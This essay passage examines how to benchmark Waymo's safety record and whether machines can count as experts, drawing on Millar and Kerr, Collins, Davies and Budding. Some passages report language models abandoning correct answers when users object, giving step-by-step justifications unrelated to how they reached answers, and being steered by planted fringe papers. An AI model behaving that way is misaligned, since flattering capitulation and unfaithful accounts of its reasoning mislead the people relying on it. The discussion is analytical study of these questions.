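Professional drivers are another possible benchmark. A report by the New York transport group Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program compared Waymo's national record with that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. City Journal, which defends Waymo, puts injury crashes at 0.71 per million miles for Waymo and 2.15 for the New York fleet. The report nevertheless said that Waymo had a "significantly higher" rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries. Miller (2026) rejects this claim.

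The claim rests on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles and 16 for-hire crashes in 1.75 billion miles. Waymo's rate is about 50 percent higher, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the report itself says the two rates could be comparable. The New York for-hire rate is also less than a twentieth of the serious-crash rate that Waymo uses for human drivers in the cities where it operates. Driving in New York can hardly be that much safer, so the two sets of data probably don't record serious injuries in the same way.

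The injury figures are more informative, but they don't show that Waymo's cars drive like experts. The same report found that New York's professional drivers had slightly higher crash rates than other drivers in the city.

Recent car models have better safety equipment, so a difference in injuries may be due to the car as well as the driver. To account for this, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer equipment therefore explains very little of the difference.

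To represent a better driver, Waymo built a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Engineers reconstruct a real crash in simulation and replace one of the drivers with the model, which starts to brake or swerve once there is enough evidence that another road user is doing something unexpected. In 2022, Waymo published results for a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which the simulated driver had to respond to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of them and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent, a difference of a few crashes.

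Researchers need to simulate a driver who is always attentive and sober because nobody can observe one for millions of miles. Real people are attentive and sober only some of the time, and nobody records how far they drive in that state. The model still does not represent an expert driver, because it covers only the last few seconds before a collision. Good drivers avoid many such situations, for instance by slowing down beside parked cars before a child appears.

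### Careful and competent drivers

Legislators face a similar choice between benchmarks. In 2020 the law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland asked the public whether an automated car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted a version of the first. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

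Because the standard names a kind of person, it covers situations nobody listed. For example, a careful and competent driver would stay behind a rolling roadblock even if no rule mentioned it. British courts already apply a standard with almost the same wording to human drivers, since careless driving means driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

Unlike a court, an engineer has to know beforehand what the imaginary driver would do. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, includes a numerical model of a competent and careful driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising the danger. An engineer can test software against that number, but it applies only to the manoeuvres that the regulation describes. Making the standard precise enough to test therefore leaves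 some situations uncovered, which is the problem the imaginary driver was meant to avoid.

The British standard also leaves open how to weigh a good overall record against a particular failing. Suppose automated cars injured far fewer people than careful drivers do but regularly ignored directions from police officers. Their overall safety could meet the standard, though no careful driver would behave that way. The Act's separate test for whether a vehicle drives legally requires an "acceptably low" risk of committing a traffic offence, but somebody still has to decide how low that is.

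Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the system depends on further regulations. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the safety principles should contain. It said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Waymo plans to make London one of its first European cities, so regulators may soon have to decide whether its record in Phoenix and San Francisco is good evidence of how its cars would perform in London.

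### Hazards that nobody listed

A crash record applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's figures include almost no driving in snow, because it rarely snows in the five urban areas they cover. In July 2026 the company was preparing to start driverless service in Denver, where snow is common, and another hundred million miles in Phoenix would add almost no evidence about how safely its cars drive in a Denver winter.

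Developers handle this partly by limiting a car's operational design domain. For example, they can keep the car off the road when it snows and collect evidence about snow separately. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of and that the car, or the people supervising it, can recognise in time.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers cars that cause harm while working as designed, rather than the broken parts and other malfunctions covered by the older ISO 26262. It explicitly includes gaps in the specification among the causes of harm. It divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and it deals with the search for conditions that nobody has thought of.

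Developers look for things that could cause a self-driving car to make a mistake, such as low sun or a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a bus. They test how the car responds to known hazards, then use varied driving and simulation to find new ones, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Unknown hazards are hard to eliminate if there are many kinds and each is rare. Suppose 1,000 hazards remain and a car meets each one once in a billion miles. Together they cause trouble about once every million miles. In 271 million miles, a fleet would meet only about 238 of them. Even if engineers fixed each of those permanently as soon as it appeared, 762 would remain, and the cars would run into trouble only about a quarter less often. If ten common hazards caused the same amount of trouble, the fleet would almost certainly find all of them over the same distance.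 Engineers can't tell in advance whether they face many rare hazards or a few common ones, but a steady supply of new kinds of incident suggests many rare ones.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a general claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For example, the claim that a car handles pedestrians safely might depend on claims about detecting them in the dark, predicting where they will walk and braking in the rain. Developers must address each item in the standard's long lists of things to consider, or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a technology.

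Writing out the safety argument can reveal an assumption that no test would have checked, such as that a remote assistant will always see the same thing as the car. Waymo prepares its own safety case and says it evaluates every new software release against set criteria. The crash data provide a later check on whether that process works.

The value of a safety case depends on how hard people look for problems. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which its makers had completed only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it full of errors. He concluded that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than thirty years. They should have looked for problems that had not yet shown up in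 service.

To guard against this, UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the claims after the cars are in use. If a company claims in its safety case that a car almost never brakes hard for no reason, it must count how often this happens and revise the argument when the number is too high. These counts can reveal a problem long before anybody is hurt, and can also show that conditions have changed since the company wrote the safety case. A new kind of failure may not affect any of the counts, so the company also has to investigate complaints and odd events that don't fit its existing categories.

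## Does expert performance make a machine an expert?

People might still refuse to call a machine an expert even if it passed every check of this kind. Some doubt its performance, meaning its results on a defined set of tasks. Others doubt its inner structure, suspecting that its right answers come from a huge number of separate associations rather than anything general. Still others deny it the standing of an expert, whose disagreement other experts must take seriously and whom they can hold to account.

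Calling a machine an expert can be a claim about its performance, its internal structure, or its standing in a community. Performance and standing don't always match in people either. A surgeon whose hands have begun to shake may keep the title for a while, and a self-taught mechanic may repair engines better than anyone with a certificate. Results can settle a dispute about performance, and experiments on a machine's internal workings can provide evidence about its structure, but standing depends on what a community decides. People who argue about expert machines often use evidence about one of these to settle another.

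### Weak tacit knowledge

Millar and Kerr start from performance and try to get a little further. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human experts have tacit knowledge, which they acquire by working alongside other experts.
2. Watson and Google's car can't enter an apprenticeship that depends on conversation.
3. Experts can still tell these machines which outputs are right, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machines to fit.
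4. The machines then get new cases right, and their written programs don't fully explain how.
5. Whatever makes up the difference does the job of tacit knowledge, so in a weak sense the machines have it.

"Weak" matters because Millar and Kerr don't claim that the machines understand or want anything. They also don't require an expert machine to explain itself. Doctors explain their advice, but their training, decisions and place among other doctors are what make them experts, and an explanation is only one way of showing expertise. Language models have since weakened step 2, because an expert can now correct a machine in conversation.

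Millar and Kerr require an expert machine to be unpredictable as well as to produce good results. They would call a machine with a highly predictable program a sophisticated tool. This condition is hard to defend, and the argument is better without it. It would probably exclude MYCIN, which matched Stanford's specialists with rules that anyone could read. It also means that a machine would go from expert to tool once researchers learned to predict its answers, even if those answers stayed the same.

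Step 4 would fail if evidence showed that a machine did well only on cases very similar to those its teachers had corrected. Watson's troubles in oncology show that success at one task is poor evidence that a machine will succeed at another.

### Who decides when they disagree?

Millar and Kerr argue that people ought to take the option that the best evidence favours, which they call the "normative pull of evidence". This is a reason to let a machine decide when it gets better results than human experts. If a doctor and a machine reach different conclusions, people can compare the reasons for each when there is time. In an emergency there may not be time, and Millar and Kerr think the machine's conclusion should then prevail.

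An invented example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that a machine is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions and a doctor in 70 percent, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 630 | 270 |
| Machine wrong | 70 | 30 |

They disagree in 340 cases, and the machine is right in 270 of those, or 79 percent. Even if their errors are not independent, whoever has the better overall record on yes-or-no questions must be right in more of the disagreements, because the cases where they agree add equally to both scores.

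The doctor will still be right in 70 of the disagreements. Millar and Kerr call a successful override "moral luck", because nothing available at the time distinguished it from an unsuccessful one. But sometimes the information available does distinguish them. Suppose that in 50 of the 340 disagreements the doctor had noticed a sign that nobody had entered into the machine, and was right in 40 of those 50. A hospital that followed the doctor in those cases and the machine in the rest would get 930 decisions right instead of 900. It could discover this by recording when and why doctors override the machine, and what happens next. Until somebody has such records, Millar and Kerr's argument is stronger, since nearly every doctor who overrides a machine will feel sure of having a good reason.

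The machine also has to be compared with the specialist on duty, who may be better than the machine even if the average specialist is not. Millar and Kerr accept that a senior doctor's better record can settle a disagreement between two people, and a better record should also be able to settle a disagreement between a person and a machine.

If the machine's error harms a patient, a court will want to know how the hospital reached its decision. Normally experts would explain the reasoning and a judge would decide whether it met the standard of care. If nobody can follow how the machine works, the hospital can point only to the machine's track record. Millar and Kerr see a paradox in this, because evidence-based reasoning leads people to rely on decisions for which they can give no evidence beyond that record. They add that there may be no faulty line of code to repair, so engineers might have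 to correct the error by training the machine further.

The paradox seems milder when one compares a machine with a drug. Millar and Kerr mention acetaminophen for a high fever, which doctors prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works. A hospital trusts a blood test over a doctor's guess, though nobody calls the test an expert. The case for letting a machine decide therefore needs only the claim about performance, and would hold even if machines could never be experts in any richer sense.

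### Collins's objection

Harry Collins, the sociologist whose laser study Millar and Kerr drew on, thinks machines lack expertise in the richer sense. On his view, expertise belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among its members. The community keeps changing its practices, and members keep up by taking part in the changes. Someone who has only a record of past practice will eventually apply it wrongly.

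In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins used this argument against expert systems. Following a rule the way people do often includes knowing when to break it, and a list of rules taken from interviews leaves out that knowledge. Users supply it themselves, usually without noticing. For example, a calculator converts 5 feet 9 inches to 175.26 centimetres, and the user knows that people don't give heights to a tenth of a millimetre.

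Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch later distinguished actions like a salute from actions like a greeting. A soldier can salute by making the same movement every time, but someone who greeted a friend with the same words and gestures every morning would soon seem to be joking or unwell. Machines can easily take over the first kind of action, but the second depends on a sense of what suits the occasion.

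Collins revised the argument in response to language models. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he grants that they come much closer to human socialisation than hand-written programs did, because they learn from the language people use. But he argues that they miss its first stage, in which children learn from a small group of people they trust, who call the same things by the same names every day. Children meet conflicting opinions only later, while a language model gets them all at once. Collins imagines a baby who can miraculously read and has the whole internet but no family. Like a language model, the baby would have no stable world, even though it would be conscious, so the objection doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious.

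A specialist has to know what to ignore. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. A physics professor had written it, and it looked professional, but the physicists decided not to pursue it because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style seemed wrong to them. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another in small groups, which language models can't join. A model might learn from published text that such papers are rarely cited, but if it rejected every rarely cited paper, it would also reject every new idea when it first appeared.

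### Testing the objection

In Collins's preferred test, the Imitation Game, a member of some group questions two hidden people, one a real member and the other pretending, and tries to tell which is which. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) reports that Collins, who is not a physicist, has twice passed as a gravitational-wave specialist after 45 years among them. The game measures fluency in a specialty's way of talking, which Collins thinks people can acquire without doing the practical work.

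A machine that passed the game would have met a demanding standard, but it might not change Collins's mind. He and Thorne say that even he would lack the general apprenticeship in physics needed to judge fringe papers as physicists do. Passing the game therefore can't by itself settle the question that matters most to them.

Other tests have given mixed results. Collins and colleagues asked several language models to write up an imaginary discovery, a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models noticed this, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for the detector. This is a weakness, though Collins and colleagues admit that writing the question took considerable expertise, and they report no comparison with human physicists. Models did well on settled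 matters. Collins and Thorne asked 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all 18 rejected the claim.

Collins and Thorne explain language models' improvements as well as their failures. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an easy variant of the Monty Hall problem, a famous probability puzzle, but about a year later language models were solving it. They attribute the improvement to people writing about the variant in the meantime, or to developers correcting the models by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented another variant, which people and models answered very differently, and predicted that the models would soon catch up for the same reason.

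No result could count against this explanation if failure shows that models can't reason and success shows that they have read the answer. Problems whose answers nobody has published provide a fairer test, and models have solved some. In Zimmerman and colleagues' experiments, one model exactly translated a few passages using the rules of newly invented languages. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which language models write proofs and a program checks them. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models can't have read the answers beforehand if nobody had written about them.

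Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics has a fixed standard of proof. They already allow that machines may contribute to research where everyone agrees on procedures, such as molecular biology. But this reply narrows their claim to fields where experts are still working out what counts as good work. A direct test would be to ask a model and some insiders which of a batch of new papers were worth reading, before anyone had discussed the papers in print. If the model's choices matched the insiders' as closely as the insiders' matched one another's, it would be hard to maintain that the judgement requires being an insider.

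### Davies's three conditions

The dispute about inner structure needs a different kind of evidence, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) approaches the dispute through the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge.

A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform to "pointy ears mean cat" and also to "slit pupils mean cat", and its answers needn't show which of these it uses, if either. At the other extreme, a system has explicit knowledge if it looks the rule up in a store of statements, as an expert system does. Davies's tacit knowledge lies in between. Nobody has written the rule down in the system, but something inside it produces all the answers that the rule describes. He set three conditions:

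1. *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs stand for something, so an observer can group them by meaning. For example, many differently worded questions ask where the Eiffel Tower is.
2. *Causal systematicity.* A single mechanism inside the system handles all the inputs in such a group. A network that has memorised each question separately fails this condition.
3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs in a group share some property that sends them to that mechanism.

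Experimenters can check the second condition by interfering with the system. If one mechanism handles every question about the Eiffel Tower, changing that mechanism should change all the answers about the tower and no others. In a network that has memorised each answer separately, changing one answer does not affect the rest.

Davies himself doubted that neural networks could satisfy the third condition. They represent a word as a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Unless all the patterns for a word share a property, they might not reach the same mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns don't have to be identical. Language models place words with similar meanings close together, and she thinks this is enough if nearby patterns go through the same processing.

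Her main evidence is an experiment Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a model's activity until it no longer gave the Eiffel Tower's correct location, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. Next they changed some of the model's weights so that it gave the location as Rome. The model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about other facts mostly stayed the same.

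Budding rightly calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to spread or affected unrelated facts. Another group later found that editing elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the experiment may not have located the mechanism. The experiment also used an early model, GPT-J. If careful edits to newer models changed only one wording at a time, her conclusion would be much weaker.

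Even if she is right, the model's knowledge is tacit only in Davies's sense, which describes how a system stores something. Polanyi and Collins used "tacit" for knowledge that people can't put into words. The location of the Eiffel Tower isn't tacit in that sense, because anyone who knows it can state it, and so can the model. A tiny network that stored the locations of two monuments could also satisfy all three conditions, but nobody would call it an expert.

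The account is still useful to Millar and Kerr, who call whatever fills the gap "tacit knowledge" but do not say what evidence would show that it is present. Intervening on a medical model could show whether its diagnoses depend on general mechanisms or on thousands of memorised cases.

### A memory with nothing hidden

Chuma and colleagues argue that some of the tacit part remains even when engineers can inspect every operation. Their example is VaCoAl, a computer memory whose operations are all simple and inspectable, which they used to trace chains of teachers and students through history.

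The memory sometimes assigns two records to the same address. In one mode it repairs every such collision. In the other it tolerates them, and each step in a chain gets a confidence *c*, usually slightly below 1. The confidence of a chain of *n* steps is the product

$$C = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n$$

With a confidence of 0.997 at each step, a chain of 5 steps scores 0.985 and a chain of 50 scores 0.86. The memory therefore favours direct routes, although it contains no statement that they are better. When the memory repairs every collision, each step scores exactly 1, all chains tie, and it falls back on dictionary order. In one ranking of scholars, this moved the mathematician Leibniz from second place to twentieth.

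Chuma and colleagues conclude that information can be tacit in two ways. Some is unstated only because nobody has used the type of query that would bring it out. The preference for direct routes is tacit in another way, because it exists only while the memory tolerates collisions, and no query in that mode returns it as a statement. They compare it with Polanyi's pianist, who may falter if he attends to his fingers. On their account, the boundary between tacit and explicit depends on how a system runs and what questions people can ask it.

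The mathematics is correct, but it proves less than the comparison with the pianist suggests. Chuma and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer can state the preference in one sentence. An engineer could also run a second copy of the memory in the other mode to get an exact record, so the preference is tacit only relative to the queries that one copy can answer. The reported results also need independent checking, since two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with Shuhari System, which sells hardware based on the memory. Chuma and colleagues agree with Collins about communities and place collective knowledge outside the memory.

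### Following a rule

A planet conforms to the law of gravitation but doesn't follow it, because nothing the planet does would count as a mistake. Wittgenstein's remarks on rules raise the question of what a machine would need to follow a rule rather than only conform to one.

Whether a machine is an expert depends in part on how it handles correction. People who follow a rule treat some of their own actions as errors and correct them. Correction alone is not enough, because a thermostat also corrects the temperature of a room. A rule-follower has to tell good corrections from bad ones at least some of the time. A language model will often revise an answer when a user objects, but it may also give up a right answer when the user is wrong.

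People can also justify what they do by citing the rule. Language models readily justify their answers, but these justifications may have little to do with how they got the answers. One of Barman and colleagues' models added many pairs of numbers correctly while giving a wrong record of the steps. People invent reasons after the fact too, so it would be unfair to demand that a machine's reasons perfectly match how it got its answer. But a teacher can use a pupil's reasons to find out whether the pupil was right by luck, and unreliable reasons are less useful for this.

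An expert who belongs to a practice also has a say in what its rules require. When the eight evaluators split evenly over MYCIN's penicillin prescription, their votes set the standard, without a vote from MYCIN. If one of the eight had prescribed the same treatment, colleagues who disagreed would have had to argue with a fellow specialist.

Experiments on the inside of a machine couldn't reveal membership, just as a chemical analysis of a banknote couldn't show that shops accept it. Budding's interventions might show how a network adds, but they couldn't show whether an answer was a mistake, and examining the adder that gives 200 + 100 as 44 couldn't show that either.

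### Human feedback as training in a practice

Defenders of language models can reply that these systems do receive training in a practice. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second predicts people will rank highly. This resembles the training through which, for Wittgenstein, people first learn to follow rules. Collins himself describes human feedback as a way of socialising a model after its initial training.

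The comparison is weakest on who gives the feedback. A rater may recognise a clear and polite answer about gravitational waves without knowing whether it is sound, so the model learns the style of a practice more reliably than its standards. Collins urges people to watch who is doing the socialising. Collins and colleagues easily changed which science a version of ChatGPT relied on, without new training, by giving it ten fringe papers about a physical constant and telling it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists had marked the ordinary version's answers between 6 and 10 out of 10, but they gave most of the altered version's answers 0 or 1. But a human actor could have followed the same instructions, so the result doesn't show that the model was unable to recognise fringe science.

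In training, raters also correct the model, but the model cannot correct them. A pupil can eventually correct others, including the teacher, whereas a model that disagrees with its raters gets a lower score. The practice also keeps changing after the model's training stops. This matters less than it did when Collins was writing about a ChatGPT whose training text ended in 2021, because developers now release new models often and many models can search the web.

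These are facts about how companies train models today, and they could change. Collins and Thorne imagine placing a model in a community of physicists, where it could learn from their conversations as Collins did. They think it would first need something like a general education in physics. They also worry that if models everywhere learned from speech, nobody could control what they picked up.

Mathematicians already have to decide what standing to give machines' results. In July 2026, as Chuma and colleagues recount, someone used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed. Anyone with the right training can check the counterexample with a short calculation, so its correctness is not in dispute. But the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that such results often come from people who can't answer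 questions or give talks about them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow than after an ordinary discovery. A model that could answer the questions, defend the proof against objections and suggest what to try next would do much of what mathematicians expect from a colleague, but they would still have to decide whether to treat it as one.
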